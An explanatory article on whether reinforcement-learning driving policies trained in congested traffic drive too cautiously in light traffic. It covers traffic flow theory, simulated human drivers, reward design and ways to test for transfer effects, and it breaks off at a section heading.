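# Why driving policies trained in congestion may be too cautious in light traffic

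## Traffic regimes and how a driving policy is learned

A driving policy is the rule by which an automated vehicle turns what it observes, such as the distance to the car ahead, into a driving action, such as braking. Engineers often produce this rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in a simulator, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. The program trains only on the traffic in the simulator. If that traffic is always dense, driving slowly and leaving plenty of room may score well. The finished policy may then drive the same way on an open road, where doing so lengthens the trip and adds little safety. This is a hypothesis, and relevant experiments have produced conflicting results.

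A traffic regime is a range of traffic conditions with its own typical density, speeds and interactions between vehicles. Motorway traffic has two main regimes, free flow and congestion.

### Density, flow and speed

Density (*k*) is the number of vehicles per kilometre of road. Flow (*q*) is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. For a steady stream of traffic, as Wu (2026), in *Macroscopic traffic models*, sets out, average speed (*v*) links the two:

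q = k × v

Ten cars per kilometre travelling at 120 km/h make a flow of 1,200 cars an hour. But speed depends on density, because drivers slow down when the car in front is close. Traffic engineers therefore plot flow against density in a graph called the fundamental diagram. Its simplest useful form is a triangle, which *Second-Order Continuum Model for Disordered Traffic* (2026) still uses for its simplicity.

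The triangle follows from a short description of drivers. Suppose that everyone travels at the free-flow speed v_f when there is room. When there isn't, everyone keeps a distance of s₀ + vT from the car ahead: a small standing distance s₀, plus the distance the car covers in T seconds. On an uncrowded road flow is then v_f × k, a straight line that rises with density. On a crowded road a car of length *l* takes up l + s₀ + vT metres, and density is one divided by that length. Solving for speed and multiplying by density gives

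q = [1 − k(l + s₀)] / T

which is a straight line that falls. It reaches zero at the jam density, 1/(l + s₀), where the cars stand still. The rising and falling lines meet at the critical density, 1/(l + s₀ + v_f T). Flow is greatest there, and above it traffic is congested.

*Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) uses values chosen as typical of German motorways: cars 5 m long, a standing distance of 2 m, T of 1.6 seconds and a free-flow speed of 120 km/h. With these values, each car takes up about 60 m of road at full speed, so the critical density is about 17 cars per kilometre and the maximum flow is about 1,990 cars an hour in one lane. The jam density is 143 cars per kilometre. At 50 cars per kilometre, well into congestion, each car has 20 m of road, speed drops to 29 km/h and about 1,460 cars pass each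 hour.

The same 1,460 cars an hour would also pass at about 12 cars per kilometre and 120 km/h. A flow figure alone therefore does not identify the regime, yet many simulation studies report how many cars enter the road each hour rather than the density of cars on it.

### Stop-and-go waves

Congested traffic seldom moves at a steady speed. He, Laval and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies*, call the stop-and-go wave the main form of freeway congestion. It is a stretch of slow or stopped cars that moves backwards along the road as cars leave at the front and others join at the rear. A driver who meets one brakes, crawls or stops, and then speeds up again. He and colleagues report that these waves move backwards at 10 to 20 km/h, that some persist for as much as 50 km, and that the flow out of one can be 25% below the road's capacity. The slope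 of the triangle's falling line, (l + s₀)/T, gives a similar backward speed of about 16 km/h with the values above.

A wave can start without an accident or a narrowing of the road. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and in dense enough traffic the disturbance grows from car to car. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, showed how sharply this depends on density. They had students drive identical cars round a 314 m circle inside a baseball stadium, aiming for 30 km/h, and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars. Jams appeared from 28 cars, and in one session with 30 cars a cluster of nearly stationary cars moved backwards at about 20 km/h. Both smooth and jammed flow occurred with between 28 and 30 cars, so density alone does not determine whether a jam forms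 near the threshold.

Tadaki and colleagues call the density at which jams begin the "critical density". In their experiment it was between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, compared with about 25 on a Japanese expressway with free-flow speeds of 120 km/h. They explain the difference by noting that a car going three times as fast needs about three times the headway. They also excluded most of the first day's data, because the drivers had been extremely cautious and the speed fluctuations typical of jams had not grown with density. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025), a simulation of the same circuit produced lasting waves with 27 or more cars, close to the result with real drivers.

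Much of the work on learned driving uses simulated circular tracks, which are convenient but exaggerate stop-and-go traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-known ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real roads typically have, with every car below 30 mph. According to *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, successive wide jams on real roads are usually 2.5 to 5 km apart and recur every 4 to 20 minutes.

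### How simulators imitate human drivers

A learning car needs other cars around it. The usual stand-in for a human driver is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues introduced. It gives a car's acceleration at each moment as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²]

where *v* is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, *s* the actual gap to the car ahead and *g* the gap the driver wants. The constant *a* is the maximum acceleration, 0.73 m/s² in the original paper. With no car in sight the last term vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap is too short the last term dominates and the car brakes. The desired gap is

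g = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

with Δv the speed at which the car is closing on its leader and *b* a comfortable rate of braking, 1.67 m/s².

In steady following, the closing speed and the acceleration are both zero, and the equations give a gap of (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴). With the original parameters, the gap is 10.9 m at 20 km/h and 65 m at 100 km/h. The time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 seconds. It rises because the acceleration that would close the gap shrinks as the car approaches its desired speed. An ordinary simulated driver therefore leaves a long gap on a fast road, so a long gap alone is not a sign of excessive caution.

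The closing-speed term matters most at the tail of a jam. A car doing 100 km/h behind one doing 20 km/h has a desired gap of about 326 m, and it starts to brake gently well before the gap shrinks to that distance.

When Treiber and colleagues simulated a ring of these drivers, traffic was stable at very low and very high densities and unstable in between, with jams that moved backwards at about 15 km/h. Researchers who train policies adjust the model to suit their purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) added random noise to each driver's acceleration to trigger waves. It also added safeguards against collisions, which the equations rule out in theory but which can occur when a computer advances time in steps. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), a software framework for learning to drive in simulated traffic, set T to 1 second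 instead of 1.6, which cuts the following distance at 20 km/h from 10.9 m to 7.6 m. The drivers around the learning car may therefore behave quite differently in two studies that both use the Intelligent Driver Model.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

Wu and colleagues' main experiment is a good example of reinforcement learning because the task is small. Twenty-two cars drive around a single-lane ring. The Intelligent Driver Model controls 21 of them, and a neural network controls the other.

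Every tenth of a second, the network receives an observation of three numbers: its car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, and the difference in speed between the two. It outputs an action, which is an acceleration. The simulator then moves all 22 cars forward and returns a reward, a number that here rises with the cars' average speed and falls with hard acceleration or braking. The policy is the function from observations to actions. During training it is partly random, giving a probability for each possible action, so that training covers different ways of driving.

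The aim is not the largest immediate reward but the largest return, the sum of all later rewards with a discount on distant ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Wu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999. At ten decisions a second, a reward 10 seconds away keeps 90% of its weight, and a reward 100 seconds away keeps 37%. A policy can therefore earn more reward overall by slowing the car now if that prevents a standstill a minute later.

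Many learning methods also estimate a value function, which gives the average return expected from a situation under the current policy. This makes it possible to evaluate an action before all its consequences are known. The value of a situation equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. Jang and colleagues describe policy gradients, a family of methods common in this field that change the network's parameters in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return.

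Proximal policy optimisation is a widely used member of the family. Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) used it to train cars to ease congestion where a side road joins a highway. The algorithm collects a batch of driving with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how far one batch can shift those probabilities, so that a run of unusual traffic does not ruin a working policy.

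The network on the ring receives only three numbers, which describe the car ahead and nothing beyond it, so it lacks most of the information that determines its return. A car ahead doing 30 km/h may be the last in a long queue or the first to get clear of one. The observations at that moment can be identical, although the best response differs. This is called partial observability, and it is modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the true state of the road from what the car observes of it. Designers can give the network a memory, so that it can infer something from the last few seconds, or supply information from further ahead. The smoothing controllers that Jang and colleagues describe, for instance, received average speeds for stretches of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, about three minutes old. Training can be faster with less information. Wu and colleagues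 needed about 6 hours with the three local numbers and about 24 with the full state of the ring.

### Two jobs for a learned vehicle

Most work on automated driving considers only the vehicle's own trip and aims to make it safe and comfortable without wasting time. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead, is an example. Under this aim, driving more slowly is justified only if it makes the trip safer or more comfortable.

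The ring experiment instead rewards the speed of every car, and one car can help the traffic behind it by driving more slowly than it could. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, the wave in a simulated ring of 30 cars dissolved after one of them began to cruise at 6.1 m/s, below the speed a typical driver would choose. On a freeway, a car can slow down before it reaches a wave and let a gap open, so that the wave dies out in the gap instead of passing to the cars behind. Ji and colleagues note that the gap may have to be as long as 320 m, and that in field trials other drivers cut into such gaps or tailgated the car holding one open.

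Slowing early need not make a car arrive later, because it would otherwise have waited in the jam. Ji and colleagues took nine weeks of rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 and calculated how smoothly each car could have driven with the same travel time and an extra gap of at most a tenth of a mile. The smoother driving would have cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 10 to 14%, depending on the lane. This saving depends on having a wave ahead to absorb. In free flow there is no wave, so a car that slows down arrives later.

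A reward can also combine a car's own delay with the speed of all traffic. In the merging task of Zhang and colleagues, each automated car loses a fixed amount of reward for every moment it remains on the road, gains in proportion to the average speed of all vehicles, and receives a bonus when it leaves. One constant sets the balance between the car's own delay and the average speed. A car that hangs back may be maximizing its reward, so judging whether it is too cautious requires knowing what that reward is.

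### The simulator's traffic is the policy's experience

A policy learns the consequences of its actions only from situations that arise in training, and these depend on settings that can look like technical details. On a ring, one such setting is the length of the track. Wu and colleagues chose it at random between 220 and 270 m for each training run, a small case of domain randomisation (deliberately varying the training conditions). With 22 cars, that gives densities of 81 to 100 per kilometre. On the triangular flow-density diagram, the critical density for their simulated drivers is about 27 per kilometre, so every run was at least three times as dense as the point where congestion begins. Steady traffic on those tracks moves at 11 to 19 km/h, although the drivers' desired speed is 108 km/h. For the first 75 seconds of each run, the human-driver model also controlled the learning car,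 to make sure that a stop-and-go wave had formed before the network took over. Training used six million samples, none of them from an open road, which amounts to about 170 hours of driving if each sample is one step of a tenth of a second.

On a road with entrances and exits, the corresponding setting is the inflow. Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies at main-road inflows of 1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 cars an hour, with the side road fixed at 200. They focused on that range because it tends to produce congestion when all the drivers are human. That range suits a policy meant to relieve jams, but it leaves out the light traffic in which the same car would also have to drive.

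## What counts as excess caution, and when transfer is to blame

A policy trained only in dense traffic may drive slowly on an open road for reasons unrelated to that training traffic. For example, its reward may favour slow driving, or a separate safety system may be holding the car back. Researchers therefore need to measure how cautious the policy is, and run a comparison that rules out other causes, before they can blame the training traffic.

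### Measuring caution

The simplest measure of caution is speed on a clear road. If the limit is 120 km/h and nothing is nearby, a car doing 90 km/h is driving cautiously. Average speed over a whole trip is less useful, because in congestion it depends mostly on the cars ahead.

When the car is following another, the time gap is a better measure of caution than the distance in metres. Ordinary simulated drivers keep a gap of about 2 seconds in both slow and fast traffic, so a policy that leaves 4 seconds is unusually cautious.

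Lane changes and merges are harder to assess, because counting the openings a car passed up requires deciding which were safe to take. Researchers more often record how long the car waited. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, simulated a car joining a slow, crowded lane from a ramp. They recorded how often it collided, how long it took to reach a point 50 m beyond the merge, and how often it did not get there within 50 seconds.

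Their results show why delay and collisions should be reported separately. One method they compared was a planner that simulates possible futures before each move instead of learning a policy in advance. When set to assume that no other driver would give way, it took the longest to merge and ran out of time most often. The extra waiting did not make it safer than the best learned policies, which merged sooner and collided in about 0.6% of runs, compared with well over 1% for the planner.

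### Excess caution and transfer artefacts

Speed and waiting time describe how a policy drives, but not whether it should drive differently. The standard for that is a matched policy, meaning one that trained with the same reward and method, but in the regime where the test takes place. Let J_r stand for the average return that a policy earns in regime *r*. The cost of having trained elsewhere is

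loss = J_r(matched) − J_r(transferred)

where the transferred policy trained in another regime and gets no further training in this one. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

A loss alone doesn't show caution, because a reckless policy that crashes more often also has one. Suppose that the reward gives credit for progress and deducts a fixed cost *c* for each collision. The loss then splits into two parts:

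loss = (P_m − P_t) − c × (C_m − C_t)

Here P is the average credit for progress on a trip and C is the average number of collisions, with *m* for the matched policy and *t* for the transferred one. The transferred policy shows excess caution when P_m is larger than P_t and any collisions it avoids are worth less under the reward than the progress it gives up.

A transfer artefact is behaviour that a policy shows in one regime only because it was trained in another. The matched and transferred policies differ only in their training traffic, so excess caution is normally a transfer artefact, unless one of the two policies failed to learn its task properly.

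Studies of transfer often use a different comparison. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a "generalization gap" as the difference between a policy's return in its training setting and its return in the test setting. This measure suits the paper's purpose of choosing good training settings, but it is less suitable for detecting caution because the two settings may offer different returns. A policy trained in a jam may earn a higher return on an open road simply because the road is empty, and still earn far less than a matched policy would.

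In an invented example, a congestion-trained policy drives at 24 m/s on an open road with a limit of 30 m/s, and the matched policy drives at 29 m/s. They collide equally often. A 10 km trip takes 417 seconds with the congestion-trained policy and 345 seconds with the matched policy. The congestion-trained policy is 72 seconds slower without being any safer, so under the definition it is too cautious and transfer is to blame.

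If the matched policy also drives at 24 m/s, training in light traffic has made no difference, so the reward is the cause, provided that both policies learned properly. Both causes can also contribute: if the matched policy drives at 26 m/s, the reward accounts for 4 m/s of the shortfall from the limit and transfer for the other 2 m/s.

Whether slower driving is too cautious also depends on how heavily the reward penalizes collisions. Suppose the slower driving in the first case prevents one collision in every 10,000 trips. Over those trips, it adds about 720,000 seconds of delay in total, or more than eight days. If the reward deducts one point per second of travel, the slower policy is too cautious only if the reward deducts less than 720,000 points for a collision. Two engineers with different rewards could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same driving.

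### The cross-regime test

The obvious experiment is to train one policy in congestion and another in light traffic, keeping the reward, learning method, observations and amount of training the same, and then test both policies in both regimes. Comparing the two policies in light traffic tests for excess caution. The congestion-trained policy's results in congestion are also needed to show whether it learned to drive competently there.

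Each set of results should give speed and collisions separately. A success rate, the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination, can hide slow driving. A car that takes 49 seconds to merge counts as a success under a 50-second limit, just like one that takes 15.

Average reward accounts for delay if the reward function penalizes it, but a low average doesn't show whether the policy drove slowly or crashed. *DiDrive* (2026), which presents a method for learning to drive from recorded data, reports success rates of 89%, 86% and 81% in simple, medium and complex traffic. The average reward also falls, from about 4,398 to 4,085. These figures don't show whether a policy made for the simplest traffic would have driven faster there.

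Some studies train policies over a wide range of densities but test them only in dense traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) trained a car to change lanes among 10 to 50 others, then evaluated it only with 50. They counted successes, collisions and time-outs separately, which makes the dense results easy to interpret, but the evaluation would not have revealed needless caution among 10 cars.

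The matched policy can also be a poor standard, because training in the right regime doesn't guarantee good driving. Cho and colleagues found this in a simulated task where cars adjust their speed near traffic lights to save energy. Policies trained separately for each of 50 traffic inflows averaged 0.41 on a normalized scale where higher is better. Training only 15 policies and using the best of them at each inflow raised the average to 0.54. In their task of controlling the traffic lights, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.865 and 0.873.

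When a transferred policy outscores the matched one, the loss is negative and doesn't reveal any excess caution. A badly trained matched policy may also drive slowly, which would lead researchers to blame the reward when transfer is at fault. Researchers can guard against both errors by training the matched policy several times from different random starting points and checking that no transferred policy outscores it.

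### Other causes of slow driving

A reward that gives too much weight to collisions can make a policy slow at every traffic density. In the extreme case, the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a parked car that nothing hits earns 0, the highest possible score. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained a policy with this reward in a simulated town and tested it at the same traffic density. It averaged 0.45 km/h and completed none of the test routes. Transfer was not to blame, because the density had not changed, and more training on open roads would not have rewarded the policy for moving.

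Less extreme rewards involve a similar trade-off. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which a larger penalty for running out of time produced a faster but riskier policy. *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* (Kamran, Simão and colleagues, 2022) reports that a reward engineered for one environment might not produce the best driving there once the traffic behaves differently. A reward tuned in congestion could therefore make even a matched policy too slow on an open road. In that case the engineer needs to change the reward, because training in light traffic would not help.

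Another possible cause is a safety layer, a separate program that checks each action a policy chooses and replaces it if it looks unsafe. In a 2021 study, Kamran and colleagues built one for intersections where parked vehicles or buildings block the view. It assumes that a hidden car is approaching at maximum speed from just out of sight, that the car ahead may brake to a standstill, and that measurements are off by three standard deviations. Kamran and colleagues warn that always assuming the worst leads to unnecessary interventions.

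They penalized the policy for every intervention and had it learn the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. The resulting policy needed 83% less intervention than a rule-based driver that always took the fastest action the layer allowed, and it took only slightly longer to cross. It was also 8 seconds faster on average than a policy trained with a standard learning method. Both the layer and the learning method can therefore affect how cautious a car appears, so a cross-regime test must keep them the same. A record of the layer's interventions would also show how much of the slow driving came from the policy's own choices.

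Traffic-smoothing controllers open gaps on purpose to help the traffic behind them. If a car's reward counts the speed of all traffic, "progress" in the definition of excess caution must include the progress of all traffic.

Learning can also fail. In a 2019 study, Bouton and colleagues trained a merging car directly in dense traffic, and it learned to stay still in the merge lane, avoiding collisions but never completing the merge. The main lane was 150 m long and held 10 to 14 cars, or 67 to 93 per kilometre, with some gaps shorter than 2 m.

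The reward is a likely explanation. The car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 for every half-second. A goal 20 seconds away was therefore worth only 0.13 points at the start, while a crash on the way would come sooner and be discounted less. Early in training, when most attempts to merge presumably fail, standing still scores better than trying. A car that stands still also gets no experience with drivers who would have let it in.

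However, policies with the same reward merged successfully in dense traffic when the car had first trained in sparser traffic. They rarely ran out of time and collided in 2% of runs or fewer. Standing still was therefore not the best policy under this reward, and the reward did not keep the first car from merging. Transfer was not to blame either, because that car was passive in the same dense traffic it had trained in.

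That car might well have stood still on an emptier road too. A researcher who tested it only there would have found that it did much worse than a matched policy and blamed transfer. Testing it in dense traffic as well would have shown that it also stood still there, so transfer wasn't the problem.

### A density test without a matched policy

Huang and colleagues' main experiment shows how hard it is to identify the cause of cautious driving without this comparison. Their method, DriveVLM-RL, uses AI models that relate images to text to calculate the reward during training. They trained policies in one town of the CARLA driving simulator with 20 each of vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, then tested them in the same town with 0, 20 and 40 vehicles. They compared DriveVLM-RL with ChatScene-PPO, whose reward favours smooth driving, and VLM-RL, their own earlier method.

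The table gives their results as averages over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ± signs. Success is the share of test routes on which the car reached its destination, and collision speed is the speed on impact.

| Vehicles | Method | Speed (km/h) | Success | Routes completed per episode | Distance (m) | Collisions per episode | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
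| 0 | ChatScene-PPO | 15.72 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.57 | 195.00 | 0.10 | 8.92 |
| 0 | VLM-RL | 17.88 ± 1.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 | 0.53 | 190.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | DriveVLM-RL | 16.38 ± 1.70 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.57 | 181.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | ChatScene-PPO | 14.78 ± 0.30 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.44 | 127.85 | 0.60 | 6.05 |
| 20 | VLM-RL | 14.38 ± 1.53 | 0.40 ± 0.00 | 0.51 | 138.08 | 0.10 | 10.09 |
| 20 | DriveVLM-RL | 14.54 ± 1.81 | 0.57 ± 0.15 | 0.57 | 186.59 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
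| 40 | ChatScene-PPO | 14.70 ± 0.28 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.41 | 90.71 | 0.80 | 4.77 |
| 40 | VLM-RL | 11.52 ± 2.73 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.37 | 99.11 | 0.50 | 6.93 |
| 40 | DriveVLM-RL | 10.69 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.46 | 127.47 | 0.30 | 2.28 |

Huang and colleagues describe DriveVLM-RL as "slightly more conservative" on empty roads, where it succeeded 70% of the time and ChatScene-PPO succeeded 90% of the time. With ten routes and three training runs, those rates equal 21 and 27 successes out of 30. But DriveVLM-RL drove about as fast, averaging 16.4 km/h to ChatScene-PPO's 15.7 km/h, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

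The failures may not have come from caution either. ChatScene-PPO's collisions are enough to explain its failures on the empty roads, but DriveVLM-RL had no collisions there. Huang and colleagues also end a run when the car stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds or strays more than 3 m from the centre of its lane. Getting stuck could be a sign of excess caution, but leaving the lane is a steering error, and the results do not separate the two.

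A similar problem affects another of their tests, in which they removed the speed and lane-keeping terms from the reward. Success fell from 57% to 40%, and they attribute this to a policy that could score well by barely moving. But its average speed was 14.0 km/h, almost the same as the full method's 14.5 km/h.

All three methods drove faster on empty roads than among 20 vehicles, by 6% for ChatScene-PPO, 13% for DriveVLM-RL and 24% for VLM-RL. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a policy keeps the speed it had in traffic when the road clears. But a policy can speed up on a clear road and still drive more slowly than a matched policy trained in light traffic.

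Every policy in the table trained with 20 vehicles, so there is no matched policy trained on empty roads, and the gap between DriveVLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO can't come from a difference in training density. The two policies also have different rewards and learning algorithms. It is unclear whether the training traffic was congested, because Huang and colleagues give the number of vehicles in the town but not the number per kilometre of road.

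DriveVLM-RL's reward could produce slow driving on its own. It sets a target speed by multiplying the maximum speed by a safety score between 0 and 1. In ordinary traffic, the score depends on how closely an overhead image of the scene matches the phrase "the road is clear with no car accidents" and how little it resembles a description of a crash. With Huang and colleagues' example thresholds, a raw score of −0.1 or less becomes a safety score of 0, and a raw score of 0.2 or more becomes 1. A raw score of 0.05 would set the target at half the maximum speed. If images of empty roads tend to score below 0.2, the reward favours driving below the maximum speed on those roads.

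Training a policy on empty roads with the same reward would help distinguish these explanations. If it also averaged about 16 km/h and failed on as many routes, the likely causes would be the reward, the learning method or the layout of the town. If it drove clearly faster, still without collisions, the likely cause would be the 20-vehicle training.

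## The argument from distribution shift, premise by premise

The case for blaming slow driving on the training traffic rests largely on an argument about distribution shift, the difference between the situations in which a policy trains and those in which engineers use it. The argument has four premises:

1. Coverage: congested training contains few long gaps and high speeds, so the network has to extrapolate on an open road.
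2. Hidden density: the same observation means different things in different regimes, and the car can't see which regime it is in.
3. Weak evidence about speed: in a queue, driving faster gains little, so training reveals little about what speed is worth.
4. Safety weight: training sets the balance between safety and progress where conflicts are common.

Any one of these could slow a policy down without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

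### Coverage

State coverage is the range of observations a policy receives in training and how often it receives each. On Wu and colleagues' ring, the average gap is 5 to 7 m, while the same simulated drivers would leave about 58 m at 100 km/h. On an open road, a policy from that ring encounters gaps at least eight times and speeds at least five times the training average. Stop-and-go waves widen the training range somewhat, because cars speed up between jams, but they hardly reach motorway speeds.

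It is easy to overestimate how well a training set covers different driving conditions. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network to copy a simulator's autopilot, using 30-second recordings balanced between left turns, right turns and driving straight on. But the network learned from windows of five frames, of which 89% showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking. Similarly, a training set with equal distances of congested and free-flowing road holds about four times as many congested samples, because a kilometre takes 124 seconds at 29 km/h and 30 seconds at 120 km/h.

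Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs, which changes how far outside the training range an open road appears. Kieto's network receives speed as tanh(v/20), with *v* in metres per second, which approaches 1 as speed rises. The autopilot's target speed of 18 mph becomes 0.38, and a motorway speed of 108 km/h becomes 0.91, which is still far from anything in the training data. The rescaling also shrinks differences between high speeds. Going from 108 to 120 km/h changes the input by less than 0.03, while going from standstill to 12 km/h changes it by 0.17.

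The policy's input also needs a way to represent an empty road. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) insert a virtual car 50 m ahead, moving at the top speed of 10 m/s, whenever no real leader is in range. Their policy therefore never receives a gap longer than 50 m. Its training covered open roads adequately if the virtual car appeared often enough, but it may have appeared rarely because the training traffic was spaced 10 to 20 m apart.

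None of this determines which way the network will err. In an invented jam, each car's gap in metres is always 2 plus its speed in metres per second. Two rules for acceleration fit it equally well:

Rule A: acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 0.3 × speed + 0.6

Rule B: acceleration = 0.3 × gap − 0.5 × speed + 0.2

Within the jam, both rules reduce to 0.8 − 0.2 × speed, so no training score can distinguish them. On a clear road where the sensor reports a gap of 60 m, Rule A stops accelerating at 22 m/s (79 km/h) and Rule B at 36 m/s (131 km/h). If the speed limit is 30 m/s, Rule A is too slow and Rule B is speeding. In real jams, gaps and speeds vary more independently, so fewer rules fit the data, and neural networks need not extrapolate linearly. But the training score still doesn't directly constrain what the networks do far outside the data.

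Experiments have found that driving networks can be too bold. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner to imitate a rule-based driver and then moved objects around in its scenes. In one scene, where a parked car pulls out, the planner correctly slowed as it approached, but when they placed the two cars less than 6 m apart, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Its training data contained no such late encounter. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a similar problem with SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. When SimLingo drove for itself, it came much closer to colliding than the driver in its training data had, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

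In both cases the training data lacked danger, whereas data from congested traffic lacks open road, so these results show only that extrapolation can make a policy too bold. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) make a more direct comparison in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained two networks on the same 10 hours of driving and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, one network hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time more often.

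If extrapolation is the problem, congestion-trained policies that differ only in their random seeds should drive at different speeds on an open road, some too slow and some too fast. Adding brief stretches of long gaps and high speeds to their training, with the leader's braking habits and the reward unchanged, should make their speeds converge. If all the policies are about equally slow, and stay slow after the addition, the cause is something other than extrapolation.

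### Hidden density

Suppose that a car can detect its leader but not the road beyond. In congestion, the leader brakes hard in 20% of encounters, because there is usually a queue ahead of it. In light traffic, it brakes hard in 1%. The car loses 10 points if the leader brakes hard and it hasn't already slowed down. Slowing early loses 0.5 points but removes that risk. All these numbers are invented. Slowing early is the better choice when the probability of hard braking is above 0.05, because the expected loss from not slowing is then more than 0.5 points.

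| Regime | Chance of hard braking | Average cost of not slowing | Cost of slowing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Light traffic | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A policy trained in congestion learns to slow behind every leader, which saves 1.5 points per encounter there. It also slows in light traffic, where the leader looks the same. There it loses 0.5 points per encounter by slowing, when it would lose only 0.1 by not slowing. Slowing is therefore worse by 0.4 points per encounter, even after counting the accidents it avoids. This is excess caution as defined earlier, even though the policy learned its training task perfectly.

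A policy trained in light traffic learns not to slow, and when moved to congestion it loses 1.5 per encounter, more than a policy moved the other way. An engineer who must train in only one kind of traffic therefore has some reason to choose congestion.

The result also depends on the penalties. If the penalty for failing to slow when necessary is 100 instead of 10, slowing is the better choice whenever the probability of needing to slow exceeds 0.005. A policy trained in light traffic would then slow too, so the congestion-trained policy would not be too cautious.

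Some real systems have a threshold of this kind. *Beyond Planning* (2026) trains a planner on expert driving with a loss that weights errors in the two directions unequally when the situation calls for braking, so the planner commits to a stop once the estimated probability of stopping exceeds 0.2. If experts stopped in 25% of similar scenes recorded in congestion and 2% of those recorded in light traffic, whether the car stopped would depend on which recordings the planner was trained on.

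Traffic density is often only partly hidden, though. Congested traffic is slow, so a vehicle ahead doing 110 km/h is good evidence of light traffic. Light and congested traffic are hard to tell apart mainly when something else explains a low speed, such as a slow lorry on an otherwise empty road. This also limits how far the first two premises can work together, because the network does not need to extrapolate to an observation that was common in training, and training can't have attached the wrong meaning to one that never occurred.

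Many policies receive only local information. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the merging cars observe the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, their own speed, the distance to the next junction, and the next car due to merge. They receive no measure of traffic density.

Giving the policy a density reading would not be enough by itself, because a policy trained only at 81 to 100 cars per kilometre has no experience of what a reading of 10 implies. In the theory of generalisation in reinforcement learning, this situation is a contextual Markov decision process, in which a context, such as density, stays fixed throughout an episode and affects what happens in it. Engineers train the policy in some contexts and test it in others.

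*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that limited training creates uncertainty even when the observation contains everything relevant. The paper calls this implicit partial observability. In its example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters. It can read a map, which it learns to do perfectly in its training zoos, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map even though the otters' location is printed on it.

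Ghosh and colleagues model this by treating each test episode as a draw from all the environments that fit the training experience, with the identity of the drawn environment hidden from the policy. If the assumed range of environments is right, a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return in the test. The best policy for the model generally needs memory, because events during the episode reveal information about the environment. A policy that is optimal for any single candidate environment can do arbitrarily badly by comparison.

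They demonstrated this with a game of naming clothes in pictures, in which a program loses a point for a wrong answer and must guess again. A program trained by a standard method repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Programs that changed their answer after a mistake matched its score in training and beat it on new pictures. A congestion-trained car that still slows behind the fiftieth steadily moving car it has followed is in a similar position, because nothing in its training rewarded it for revising its response.

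Ghosh and colleagues are mainly concerned with having too few training contexts, but training in congestion also biases which contexts are included. Nor does their theory predict whether errors will be cautious or bold. The prediction of caution comes from the braking example, where the hazard is more common in training than in use.

An experiment could isolate the effect of hidden density by varying only how often leading cars brake hard. Two policies would train among cars with the same range of speeds and gaps, but the leading car would brake hard in 20% of encounters for one policy and 1% for the other. Both would then drive in the same light traffic. Their training coverage would be nearly equal, so a difference in speed would have to come from how often the same observations had preceded hard braking in training.

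### Weak evidence about speed

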